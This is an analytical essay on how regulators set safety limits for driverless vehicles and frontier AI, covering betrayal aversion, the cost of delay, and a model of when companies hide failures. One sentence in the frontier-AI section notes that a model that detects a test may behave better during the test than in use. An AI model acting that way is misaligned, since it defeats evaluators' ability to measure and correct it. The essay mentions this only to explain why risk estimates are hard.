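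The government considered and rejected a numerical target. Early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results, collision figures arrive only after the vehicles are in use, and problems with some police forces' data make local comparisons unreliable. Officials would therefore judge how a vehicle behaves, including whether it anticipates hazards and adapts to the weather.

Examiners judge learner drivers this way, but the method may work less well for software. An examiner who watches a person drive well for 40 minutes can assume that the person would also recognize a lorry lying on its side, but software that drives just as well might not recognize it. The government would also look at simulations and track tests, which should catch some of these faults.

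The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, a summary by the law firm CMS. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) prohibits "unreasonable risk", meaning a higher overall risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations. Manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, taking into account any available information on accidents, the performance of careful drivers and the state of the art. A footnote suggests an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, but a manufacturer can use another measure if it can show that the risk is not unreasonable.

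In its comments on the draft, ETSC said that authorities, not manufacturers, should set acceptable safety levels. The Commission kept the provision that lets manufacturers set them. An approval authority still has to accept the manufacturer's case, but two authorities could approve vehicles with quite different risks.

The EU also limits risk by allowing manufacturers to register no more than 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added technical rules for automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h so that the European Commission could lift the cap for that use first.

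In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully driverless systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The adopted text is Regulation 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). According to the British consultation, the rules require a driverless system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and should take effect in early 2027.

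Manufacturers will have to present a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) and run a safety management system, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They will use both to show that they have met the aim set by the comparison with human drivers.

An older UN rule, Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, also uses human driving as its baseline. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) criticizes the regulation for not tying the comparison to the conditions in which the system operates. Without that link, a system that runs only on dry motorways could look safer than human drivers only because humans also drive on icy country lanes.

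In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no government body approves a model before it goes on sale. Those standards cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors, but not how well software drives. Waymo could therefore put its software into ordinary cars that already met the standards without proving to NHTSA that the software drove safely.

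A vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption from federal safety standards. NHTSA can grant one if the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards, but the usual exemption has covered only 2,500 vehicles a year. The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill introduced in early 2026, proposed raising this limit to 90,000 and requiring companies to prepare a safety case.

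Federal regulators act mainly after launch, when NHTSA can force a recall over a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. A software recall usually means an update. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after some had passed stopped school buses. States can be stricter. For example, California barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026.

| Rules | Standard for driving | Who judges it before launch | Position in late 2026 |
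|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | equal to careful and competent drivers | transport secretary | Act passed, principles published in draft |
| European Union | no more risk than comparable manual vehicles | approval authority, using the manufacturer's criteria | in force, with a cap on numbers for most uses |
| UN Regulation 185 | at least equal to competent and careful drivers | approval authority | adopted, expected to take effect in early 2027 |
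| United States, federal | no unreasonable risk | manufacturer | in force, with control mainly through recalls |

### What one death in ten million hours means

The EU's indicative figure is the only number in these rules that can be compared with the surveys. It is one death per ten million hours of driving, but human driving risk is usually measured per kilometre, so the conversion depends on speed. At 50 km/h, ten million hours of driving covers 500 million kilometres, which gives a rate of 2 deaths per billion kilometres. Human-driven traffic in 20 EU countries averaged about 5 deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres between 2022 and 2024, according to ETSC. A vehicle that just met the EU figure at 50 km/h would therefore be about 2.5 times as safe.

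At a speed of v km/h, the limit is 100/v deaths per billion kilometres. The rate for human driving is 5, so the vehicle has to be v/20 times as safe as human driving.

| Average speed | EU figure per billion km | Times as safe as average EU driving |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 30 km/h | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 50 km/h | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 80 km/h | 1.25 | 4.0 |
| 110 km/h | 0.9 | 5.5 |

People surveyed in China and South Korea wanted self-driving cars to cause 4.7 and 5.5 times fewer deaths, respectively, than human drivers. At 50 km/h, the EU figure is about half as strict as that, but it becomes stricter per kilometre as speed rises. A shuttle averaging 20 km/h could meet it by being as safe per kilometre as the average European vehicle, while a car averaging 110 km/h would have to be as safe as the South Korean respondents wanted.

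The speed in this calculation is the average over the whole trip, including time at traffic lights, so a city taxi could well average nearer 20 km/h than 50. The human death rate on the roads it uses is also unlikely to be 5 per billion kilometres. The Brussels Times' *EU road deaths drop slightly in 2025, but major safety goals at risk* reports that 53% of EU road deaths in 2024 happened on rural roads, 38% in urban areas and 8% on motorways. Traffic is not divided in the same proportions, so the death rate per kilometre varies by road type. National rates also differ by a factor of about four between the safest and most dangerous groups of countries in ETSC's comparison. If human drivers in one country caused 2.5 deaths per billion kilometres, a car averaging 50 km/h would need to be only 1.25 times as safe as they are.

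ETSC's rate also includes deaths that no automated car could cause, such as those of cyclists who fall without hitting anyone. If such deaths made up a fifth of the total, excluding them would lower the baseline to 4 and the multiple at 50 km/h from 2.5 to 2.

A manufacturer could not easily prove that it had met the figure. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one death in ten million hours, it would need about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each driving 3,000 hours a year, would take almost seven years to accumulate that many hours.

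The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) therefore offers other methods in its official guidance. Manufacturers can simulate scenarios and weight each by how often it happens, or replay recorded trips with new software. They can also break a failure into independent parts, much as aircraft engineers do. If a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 10,000 for unrelated reasons, both will miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million encounters. But if a bug in the software that combines their signals makes the car ignore both, the true failure rate could be far higher.

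### Thresholds for general-purpose AI

Leading AI developers mostly base their limits on what a model can do, not on how likely it is to cause harm. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is typical. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. Before releasing such a model, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it sets no maximum probability for it.

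A capability threshold is practical because a company can test, before anyone is hurt, whether a model helps novices with laboratory work. But capability is only one part of risk. The same model is more dangerous if its safeguards are easy to remove or if more people want to misuse it.

These limits are also easier to change than a law. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This exception weakens the requirements, because they depend partly on what competitors do. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to stop training more capable models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, partly because it thought that pausing alone would not make the world safer.

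The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, makes this approach more formal. Developers who sign it must define risk tiers, based at least partly on capabilities, and decide in advance which risks they will accept. They must do this for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also leave a safety margin, but they choose the tiers themselves and do not have to state a maximum probability of disaster. The code is voluntary, but the EU AI Act that underlies it is binding and lets the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026.

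California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk, which includes the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. HSE's criterion for large accidents starts at almost the same number of deaths, but unlike SB 53 it also sets a limit on how likely such an accident can be.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend that companies first decide what probability of harm is acceptable and then use it to set their capability thresholds. They would still base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because estimates of the risk itself are too unreliable.

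The physicist Max Tegmark has urged companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a highly advanced AI, citing Arthur Compton's concern before the first nuclear test that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to a 1959 account by the writer Pearl Buck, Compton would not have gone ahead if the odds of this had been worse than about three in a million. With today's population, a three in a million chance of killing everyone means about 25,000 expected deaths. Other physicists on the project said they had found the disaster to be impossible and had never given it a probability, so Compton's figure may not have been a calculated limit.

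Such probabilities are hard to estimate for several reasons. No AI catastrophe on this scale has happened, so developers have no accident record like aviation's to work from. They can estimate the probability of each step towards a catastrophe, such as someone attempting an attack, the safeguards failing and the model's help making the difference, and multiply the results. But if each of five estimates could be wrong by a factor of three, the product could be wrong by a factor of 243 if all the errors point the same way, or about 12 if they partly cancel out. Unlike mechanical faults, attackers also adapt to safeguards. A model that detects a test may behave better during the test than in use.

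In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median among forecasters with strong track records was 0.38%. If a regulator set the limit at 1%, whether AI met it would depend on which group the regulator asked. Both estimates are far above any risk that HSE or an aviation regulator would accept for a disaster of that size, although they cover all AI development over most of a century, not one company's model.

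### Chosen risks and imposed risks

None of these limits includes a factor for betrayal, but regulators treat some deaths as worse than others. The best-known argument for doing so is in the engineer Chauncey Starr's *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). Starr compared the death rate per hour of various activities with their monetary benefits, and concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them, such as electricity generation.

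Critics attacked both the method and the number. Starr relied on revealed preferences, but people may not know about the risks they live with or be able to avoid them. The method also requires a clear line between chosen and imposed risks. Starr counted driving as voluntary, although some people have no other way to get to work. In 1975 Otway and Cohen reanalysed the data and found that the results depended heavily on the assumptions. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein later asked people directly about risks and found that much of the apparent dislike of imposed risks had other explanations, such as dread and the possibility of many deaths at once.

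HSE's maximum risk for the public is a tenth of its maximum for workers. The gap runs in the same direction as Starr's but is much smaller than his factor of 1,000. Betrayal aversion explains it poorly, because a worker has a contract with her employer and relies on it daily for her safety, while a neighbour may never have heard of the company. If broken trust were the reason, the maximum for workers should be lower than the one for the public. A more natural explanation is that workers are paid and have some choice about the job.

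Applied to driverless taxis, Starr's argument would mean a stricter limit on the risk to pedestrians than on the risk to passengers, because only passengers have chosen the ride. Betrayal aversion would tend to favour a stricter limit for passengers, because they have trusted the company. None of the vehicle rules described here sets separate limits for the two groups.

### Dreaded deaths and protective devices

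In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, HSE also valued preventing a death from cancer at twice the figure for a road death, reasoning that people would pay more to avoid it. If the deaths in the ALARP example above were from cancer, a company would have to spend up to twice as much to prevent them. However, cancer usually involves a long illness, so much of the extra weight could be for suffering.

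British railways are a closer parallel to driverless taxis, because passengers rely on the operator for their safety. Around 2000, the industry valued preventing a death in an accident with several victims nearly three times as highly as preventing a death in an accident with one. But when Chilton and colleagues (2002) asked the public to weigh one kind of death against another, people valued preventing a death on the railways about as highly as preventing one on the roads. The industry's weighting was therefore larger than the public seemed to want.

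Airbags are the best test of whether regulators treat protective devices separately. By late 1997, NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved about 2,600 Americans and killed just under 90, more than half of them children. On those figures, airbags did more harm than good if each death they caused counted as more than about 30 ordinary deaths. The choices of many of Koehler and Gershoff's participants implied a weight of 100. NHTSA kept airbags compulsory, but it allowed manufacturers to make them less forceful and let people at particular risk have an off switch fitted. From 2000, it also required tests designed to protect children and small adults from the airbag.

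NHTSA set separate requirements for harm that the device caused, but it did not give that harm anything like the weight the experiment implied. Even the separate requirements can be explained without betrayal aversion, because airbag deaths had a known cause that engineers could fix fairly cheaply, and ALARP alone would have justified the fix.

### Where public reaction has had a documented influence

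In a few places, official documents show public attitudes influencing decisions about limits. The most direct example is the JRC guidance, which explicitly lets manufacturers consider the "particular low societal acceptance of crashes" involving automated vehicles when they set their criteria. Manufacturers may therefore be stricter with a machine because of how people react to it, but they don't have to be, and the guidance gives no number. It also doesn't specify whether the low acceptance comes from betrayal, fear or unfamiliarity.

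The British government consulted the public and then declined to set a standard higher than "careful and competent" driving. Research by DG Cities, described in the consultation, found that a higher standard could significantly increase support for automated vehicles. In workshops for the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, people moderately supported "careful and competent", and supported it more once they understood that it meant better than average. The government decided that the benefits of earlier deployment outweighed the case for a higher standard. Public opinion clearly influenced the discussion, but there is no sign that it raised the standard.

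Older British guidance allows for public reaction more generally. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* says society may want to control risks that offend its sense of fairness, and gives the reaction to a major disaster as an example. Government appraisal guidance, *Managing risks to the public*, tells officials to find out what people are concerned about and why, alongside the technical analysis. Its method for assessing concern includes dread, control and trust in the organisations that manage the risk. This is the closest any of these official documents comes to counting trust, but it measures whether people trust the organisation now, not how much worse they would feel if it let them down.

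Fear of a public outcry may have shaped the airbag rules, the extra value for rail deaths or California's action against Waymo, but each also has an ordinary safety rationale. To show that betrayal aversion changed a limit, a researcher would need evidence that officials set it lower than the size and probability of the harm could justify, and that they did so because people had trusted the source of the harm. None of the rules described here comes with such evidence.

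## Whether risk limits should be stricter for trusted systems

Regulators have not openly tightened a limit because people trust the system it covers. Whether they should depends on what the stricter limit is meant to do. It could spare people the pain of betrayal, give companies a reason to behave well, or account for what one failure implies about the risk of another.

### Counting betrayal as a loss

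The welfare argument for stricter limits has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Being betrayed is a real loss, on top of any injury or death.
2. Risk limits should count all the real losses that a system may cause.
3. Regulators can measure the loss from betrayal.
4. Therefore, a system that people trust should face a stricter limit than an equally dangerous one that they don't.

The loss in the first premise is clearest when the victim survives. If a company lied about its brakes and a passenger lost a leg, she has to live with the injury and with knowing that the company deceived her. A passenger who dies feels nothing, so after a fatal crash, her family and the people who still use the service bear the loss.

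The apparent loss from betrayal may really be ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds, as Li and colleagues argued. If so, regulators could require companies to publish the odds instead of setting a stricter limit. Experiments that hid betrayals from players suggest that betrayal itself is a loss for at least some people, but the betrayer in those experiments was a person. A company that breaks its word probably causes this kind of loss too, but a car that merely malfunctions may not.

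Some preferences rest on mistakes, as part of the resistance to the safer airbag seems to, and this weakens the second premise. A regulator can avoid much of this problem by counting the distress people suffer after a betrayal and ignoring the odds they demand beforehand. But nobody has measured that distress in units a regulator could weigh against a death. Counting all losses also weakens the case for stricter limits, because the losses include people who die while a useful system waits for approval.

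The third premise is the weakest. Across six countries, people on average tolerated about 1.3 times as much risk from chance as from another person, while the airbag choice implied a weight on betrayal above 100. A factor of 1.3 would tighten the EU's indicative limit from one death in ten million hours to one in 13 million, and a factor of 100 would tighten it to one in a billion. Neither the small-stakes games nor the airbag choice measures how much extra weight people give to betrayal in a fatal crash.

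A loss may exist even if no one has measured it. But a factor of 1.3 or less would hardly matter in practice, because regulators don't know the underlying risk that precisely. For example, Waymo's cars may have cut serious crashes by anywhere from 85% to 99%, a fifteenfold range in the number that remain.

The conclusion also has the odd consequence that a company with a terrible reputation could be allowed to run a more dangerous service than its rivals, because its customers would have less trust to lose.

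### Sunstein against Koehler and Gershoff

In the airbag choice, over two-thirds of participants took the car with the higher risk of death. In a 2005 article, Sunstein treats this as the misapplication of a good rule, which is to punish betrayals of trust and never reward them. The rule works well for people. A family whose babysitter steals from them loses more than the money, since they may never feel comfortable with a babysitter again. But the rule does not suit airbags, and Sunstein thinks people should choose a safety product if and only if it lowers their total risk.

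Koehler and Gershoff reply that this test leaves out real harms. A driver's death from an airbag can make the driver's family and friends distrust carmakers and safety agencies, and can make people feel more vulnerable in general. In one of their studies, bad feelings about an exploding airbag went along with a sense that the social order had broken down. They agree that it would be unreasonable to avoid betrayal no matter what had to be sacrificed, but think that some sacrifice may be reasonable.

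Sunstein gave two answers. The first is that the buyer would have to be a perfect altruist, since she would be raising her own risk of death to spare other people some distrust. This seems too strong, because she may care a good deal about her own family's bitterness, and she too would feel vulnerable while she is alive. The second is that the defence is circular. Airbag deaths cause this special distress only because people are averse to betrayal, so the distress cannot show that the aversion is reasonable.

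The circularity matters if the question is whether people reason well, but much less if a regulator is deciding what to do. Grief also exists only because people mind losing each other, and a regulator who ignored it for that reason would be mistaken. If one death from a vaccine will make thousands of people refuse it, the resulting deaths from disease are real even if the refusals are foolish.

The size of the effect is a bigger problem for Koehler and Gershoff. Their participants' choice would be justified only if the distrust caused by each airbag death were as bad as about 99 further deaths. Koehler and Gershoff's reply supports giving betrayal some weight, but Sunstein can accept that and still call the participants' choice an error.

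Sunstein also predicted that people would be just as averse to betrayal when buying safety devices for friends or relatives. Koehler and Gershoff later found a weaker effect when people chose for a stranger. This doesn't refute Sunstein's prediction, but a moral rule ought to apply to strangers too. Part of the aversion may therefore be dread of one's own death, which regulators have less reason to copy.

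### Whether fear of hurting people keeps partners honest

Even an unreasonable feeling can be useful if it makes other people behave better. The main evidence is in *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion*, where Aimone and Houser had 228 people play a trust game with real money.

An investor could split $10 evenly with a partner or trust him. If she trusted him, the $10 became $30, and he either shared it equally or kept $28 and left her $2. In the ordinary version, her payment showed her what he had done. In the shielded versions, a computer paid her according to a random draw from all the partners' decisions, so she faced the same odds but never learned whether her own partner had betrayed her.

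At first, the researchers shielded investors without telling the partners. Then they ran a new version in which everyone knew.

| Version | What partners believed | Investors who trusted | Partners who kept the money | Average return from trusting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | the investor will find out | 65.4% | 66.3% | $6.38 |
| Shielded, partners unaware | the investor will find out | 92.0% | 66.3% | $6.38 |
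| Shielded, everyone aware | the investor won't find out | 58.8% | 85.3% | $3.91 |

(The 66.3% pools all the partners who expected the investor to find out, including some from a further version in which investors could choose whether to know.)

More partners kept the money when they knew that investors would not feel the pain of discovering a betrayal, so some had been holding back to avoid causing that pain. Trusting then earned investors less on average than the safe $5. Investors seem to have expected this, since fewer of them trusted.

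The effect is statistically significant but imprecise. The percentages correspond to 29 of 34 partners in the new version and 53 of 80 before, and the true difference could plausibly be from 3 to 35 percentage points. The new version also changed more than the partners' beliefs about pain. Partners now knew their decisions would go into a pool, so a partner who kept the money was no longer taking it from the particular woman who had trusted him. Some of the extra betrayals may have occurred because partners felt less responsible. Everyone also sat in the same room and studied both sets of instructions, whereas investors and partners had previously sat apart.

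A follow-up, *Harnessing the Benefits of Betrayal Aversion*, identifies giving people the option to avoid painful details as one way to reduce the pain of betrayal while keeping partners honest. An investor with this option can still choose to learn the details, so her partner still risks being found out.

The game was anonymous and lasted one round, so nobody could punish a partner in any version, and only his conscience could restrain him. Companies face lawsuits, lost customers and bans, which are stronger restraints. But conscience is probably weaker in a company, because an engineer who approves a slightly worse sensor will never know which passenger it hurts. Partners in the last version of the game were in a similar position, since any payment they made would go into a pool, and most of them kept the money.

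If the experiment applies here at all, it supports outside penalties for betrayal rather than a stricter limit on every trusted system. Such a limit would burden honest and dishonest companies alike and give neither a reason to be honest. A penalty for breaking a promise, or a limit that tightens only for a company that has misled its regulator, would encourage honesty more, though a heavy penalty can also tempt a company to hide a failure.

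Public anger is a poor guide to how large a penalty should be. Sunstein describes an experiment by Baron and Ritov on penalties for harm from vaccines and contraceptive pills. In one case, a higher penalty would lead the company to make a safer product, while in another it would make the company stop selling the product, leaving less safe ones on the market. Most participants, including a group of judges, chose the same penalty in both cases.

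### What one failure reveals about the next

A betrayal can also be evidence that a company is careless. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 5% chance that a company tests its software carelessly. A careless company has a 50% chance of a serious hidden fault in any year, and a careful one has a 2% chance. Out of 1,000 such companies, 50 would be careless and 25 of those would have a fault in a given year, as would 19 of the 950 careful ones. A fault therefore raises the chance that the company is careless from 5% to about 57%. The regulator would learn much less about other trees from a branch that fell in a storm.

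A software fault is more serious than one driver's mistake because every car has it. One car's failure is therefore much stronger evidence about the rest of the fleet than one person's mistake is about other drivers. In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 taxis that could not reliably recognize closed freeway ramps and construction zones. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, all of them had the fault. In November the company issued two more recalls because cars entered closed freeway lanes and did not stay stopped for police hand signals. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number at 4,488 vehicles, the entire fleet.

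The second round of freeway recalls was also evidence about Waymo's ability to fix faults. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes that nobody reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane problem, but California's motor vehicle department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". There is a similar doubt about Waymo's fix for cars that passed stopped school buses, which the company said it had finished installing on 17 November 2025. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the incidents reported to the regulator happened after that date. This is a good reason to check whether the fix worked, but it does not prove that it failed, because the later incidents were collected over nearly a year and the company was driving more.

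Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, point out that putting the same computer driver in every car also undermines safety forecasts, which usually assume that crashes are independent. Suppose two fleets each cause an average of ten deaths a year. In the first, crashes are independent, and the yearly toll is nearly always between 4 and 17. The second normally kills nobody, but each year there is a 1% chance that a faulty update kills 1,000 people before the company can withdraw it. After ten years, there is a 90% chance that the second fleet has killed nobody.

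In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) quotes Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, suggesting that companies "reset the odometer" on their safety data after a major update. Taken literally, this would prevent a company that often makes major updates from ever building up enough miles to show that its cars are safe. A regulator could instead discount old miles according to how much of the software had changed.

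These arguments don't depend on feelings, but they support a stricter limit only in certain conditions. If a regulator can estimate the risk well, it should respond to a failure by raising its estimate and keeping the limit the same. A car then comes off the road only if its new estimate exceeds the limit. A stricter limit makes sense as a safety margin when the estimate is poor, particularly if a fault could spread through a fleet faster than anyone could detect it, or if the regulator relied on data from a company that has since proved unreliable. Software updates can also repair a fleet overnight, so the margin should be smaller for a company that has shown it can find and fix faults quickly.

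The margin would make just as much sense for a fleet that nobody trusted. Trust matters to this argument mainly because people who trust a system stop checking it. For example, a passenger asleep in the back won't notice that her taxi is heading into a closed lane.

### The cost of waiting

Stricter limits can cause deaths by delaying a system that is already safer than what it would replace. The research organisation RAND made the best-known attempt to estimate how many. Its *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model that Nidhi Kalra and David Groves used to compare early and late introduction of autonomous vehicles in 500 scenarios for the United States.

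In one scenario, self-driving cars that were 10% safer than the average driver went on sale in 2020. They improved until they were about 90% safer in 2035, and had saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators insisted on nearly perfect cars, which arrived in 2040 and had saved 580,000 lives by 2070, about 520,000 fewer. Across the scenarios, introducing the cars early saved more lives in the long run, and in most of them it also saved more in the short run.

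These were never forecasts, and no company was selling driverless cars to the public in 2020. The result depends heavily on the assumption that cars become safer by driving more miles on public roads. Waymo's record partly contradicts this, since the company reports 82% fewer injury crashes with only a few thousand taxis. If a small fleet can learn that much, a limit on numbers costs far less than the model implies. (Kalra's husband was president of a self-driving vehicle company at the time. RAND says that this had no influence on the work.)

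Koopman and Widen object that early introduction may put today's road users at greater risk to benefit different people in the future. This objection applies only if the first cars are more dangerous than human drivers, and RAND assumed they would be 10% safer. But a regulator could not have confirmed that from death counts. At the 2025 American death rate, a fleet that was 10% safer would have to drive about 22 billion miles to have a 50% chance of showing it with 95% confidence. That is about 80 times as far as Waymo had driven by June 2026. A rule that admits cars once they are 10% safer would therefore rely in practice on someone's belief that they are.

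Bailey and Erickson (2019), in *Selling AI*, argue that claims that self-driving cars will save lives present them as the only answer to road deaths and draw attention away from other measures. If safer streets would have prevented half the deaths anyway, delaying the cars would lead to half as many additional deaths. Zipper adds that pleasant driverless cars would encourage people to travel more. An 11% increase in driving would cancel almost all the benefit of cars that are 10% safer per mile.

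NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) gives quarterly figures that add up to 19,465 deaths for the second half of 2025. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) reports another 16,750 for the first half of 2026, bringing the total for the year to 36,215. If driverless cars could take over a tenth of all driving, and that tenth carried average risk, they would replace driving that kills about 3,600 people a year.

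Suppose that cars available today would halve those deaths and save 1,800 lives a year. A stricter limit requires them to be five times as safe as human drivers, which takes another three years. During the delay, 5,400 people die whom today's cars would have saved. The better cars then save 2,900 lives a year, 1,100 more than today's cars would. If today's cars would never have improved, the extra lives saved make up for those lost in the delay about five years after the better cars arrive. If they would have improved just as quickly in use, the strict limit never makes up for those deaths. A regulator therefore has to judge whether the limit would make companies improve their cars faster.

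If a death caused by a self-driving car counts as w deaths caused by human drivers because it also involves betrayal, the cars must be w times as safe as human drivers to be worth having.

| Weight on each death in a driverless car | Reduction in deaths needed | Yearly deaths allowed in place of 3,600 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | just under 3,600 |
| 1.3 | 23% | 2,800 |
| 2 | 50% | 1,800 |
| 100 | 99% | 36 |

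At a factor of 1.3, cars that halve deaths are clearly worth having, but at a factor of 100, a regulator would have to reject cars that prevent 98% of deaths, and about 3,500 more people would die each year as a result.

Kalra gave one argument for a stricter standard, which is that a backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry. She thought the right standard was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. In the example, a ten-year halt would lead to up to 29,000 deaths, so the three-year delay would be worth it if it cut the chance of such a halt by more than about 19 percentage points. This argument works even if Sunstein is right that betrayal aversion is a mistake, because a backlash could halt the industry whether or not it was reasonable. But it works only if safer cars make a backlash less likely. The crash that preceded the end of Cruise's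 programme caused outrage because of how the car behaved and because regulators found that the company had not been truthful. A lower average crash rate would not have fixed either problem.

### Equal deaths from acting and from failing to protect

Suppose a city has 100 road deaths a year and can install one of two systems. An emergency brake leaves humans driving, never causes a crash itself, and prevents 80 of the deaths, leaving 20. A driverless system prevents 95 of the deaths but causes 15 new ones, so the total is also 20.

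A regulator who only counts deaths has no reason to prefer either system. The welfare argument supports choosing the brake, but its strength depends on the weight. At a weight of 1.3, the driverless system's toll counts as 24.5 deaths, so the regulator should choose the brake unless it misses more than 24 people. At 100, the toll counts as 1,505 deaths, and the city would do better to install nothing and let 100 people die. That conclusion is hard to accept, which is a good reason to reject a weight of 100 for public decisions.

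The deterrence argument doesn't separate the two systems in the same way, because what each company knew and promised matters more than whether its product caused deaths or failed to prevent them. The driverless company deserves a penalty if it knew about the fault behind the 15 deaths. So does the brake's maker if it knew that a better sensor would have saved ten more people and left it out to save money.

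Fairness may matter more than either. The brake makes nobody worse off than if the city had done nothing, whereas the driverless system kills 15 people who would otherwise have lived. If those deaths could fall on anyone, every resident's risk still falls, because total deaths drop from 100 to 20. If they are all cyclists who were fairly safe before, the system has moved risk onto them. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, gives an extreme version in which yearly American road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding driverless car that ran a red light. Few people would call that a success. None of the objectionable features in this example requires the victims to have trusted the car, but because the example combines several, it cannot show which of them people would object to most.

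The information argument can favor either system. Engineers may be able to trace the 15 deaths to a fault and remove it, which would leave only 5, while the 20 deaths with the brake may be ones that no brake could prevent. But the brake has a limited worst case. If it stops working altogether, the city goes back to about 100 deaths, or somewhat more if drivers have come to rely on it. A bad update to the driverless system could kill far more than 100. That risk is a reason to set a separate limit on the deaths the driverless system causes, at least until it has a long record, and the reason would hold even if nobody in the city trusted either system.

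## Why developers might hide failures

A heavy penalty for failures gives a company a reason to prevent them and a reason to hide those it did not prevent. Betrayal aversion could strengthen both reasons, because people who feel betrayed may punish a failure more and a cover-up even more. A simple model helps show which effect is stronger.

### When hiding a failure pays

Suppose a company learns that its product has hurt someone, and nobody outside the company knows that the product was at fault. Disclosing this costs D, which includes compensation, fines, repairs and lost customers. Hiding it costs nothing if nobody finds out. If somebody does find out, which happens with probability q, the company pays D anyway plus an extra cost C for the cover-up. A company that only wants to minimise its expected cost will hide the failure when

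q(D + C) < D

which is the same as C < D(1 − q)/q.

| Chance that a cover-up comes to light | Extra cost needed to deter it, as a multiple of D |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 30% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 0.25 |

If the chance of discovery, q, is 30%, a company facing a $10 million disclosure cost will disclose a failure only if the extra cost of a discovered cover-up, C, is more than $23.3 million. Raising q is a powerful alternative to raising C, since increasing q from 10% to 30% has the same effect as nearly quadrupling C.

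Public anger at the accident raises D, and anger at a cover-up raises C. A company with a D of $10 million and a C of $25 million discloses, because hiding has an expected cost of 0.3 × $35 million = $10.5 million. Now suppose customers feel betrayed by the accident, which adds $4 million to D, and would feel further betrayed by a cover-up, which adds $6 million to C. Disclosure then costs $14 million and hiding has an expected cost of 0.3 × $45 million = $13.5 million, so the company hides the failure. If betrayal added $12 million to C instead of $6 million, hiding would have an expected cost of $15.3 million and the company would disclose.

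If betrayal multiplies both costs by the same factor, the choice doesn't change, because it depends only on the ratio of C to D. The effect of the public's aversion to betrayal therefore depends on whether people direct their anger mainly at the crash or at the lie.

People may feel more betrayed by a cover-up than by the fault itself, because the company knowingly chooses to lie, whereas the fault may be its engineers' honest mistake. In the advice experiments, people avoided the human adviser after a warning about deliberate harm but not after one about accidental error. However, if a company has promised safety, people may feel betrayed as soon as anyone is hurt, before it has a chance to lie. An experiment could measure both effects by telling participants about the same taxi injury and varying whether the company had promised safety and whether it disclosed the fault or got caught. If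 the promise added $1 million to the fine after prompt disclosure, it would make disclosure more attractive at a q of 0.3 only if it also added more than $2.3 million to the extra fine for a cover-up.

### What a higher cost buys

The model so far covers only what happens after a failure, so it leaves out prevention. A higher D also makes companies spend more on preventing failures, which could outweigh the harm from extra secrecy.

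Suppose that doubling the safety budget halves the number of failures. A company that minimises its total cost will then have failures in proportion to 1/√L, where L is the company's average cost per failure. In the example, L was $10 million before anyone felt betrayed, and $13.5 million once betrayal had led the company to hide failures. If it had 100 failures before, it now has about 86. It used to disclose all 100, but now about 60 of the 86 stay hidden. If more than about one in four of these hidden failures leads to another that disclosure would have prevented, the public is worse off than before.

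With the larger rise in C, the company discloses its failures and L is $14 million, so there are about 85 failures and the public hears of every one. Anger at cover-ups therefore makes companies more careful as well as more honest. Anger at accidents becomes less useful once a company has decided to hide them, because each extra dollar of D then adds only 30 cents to the expected cost of a failure.

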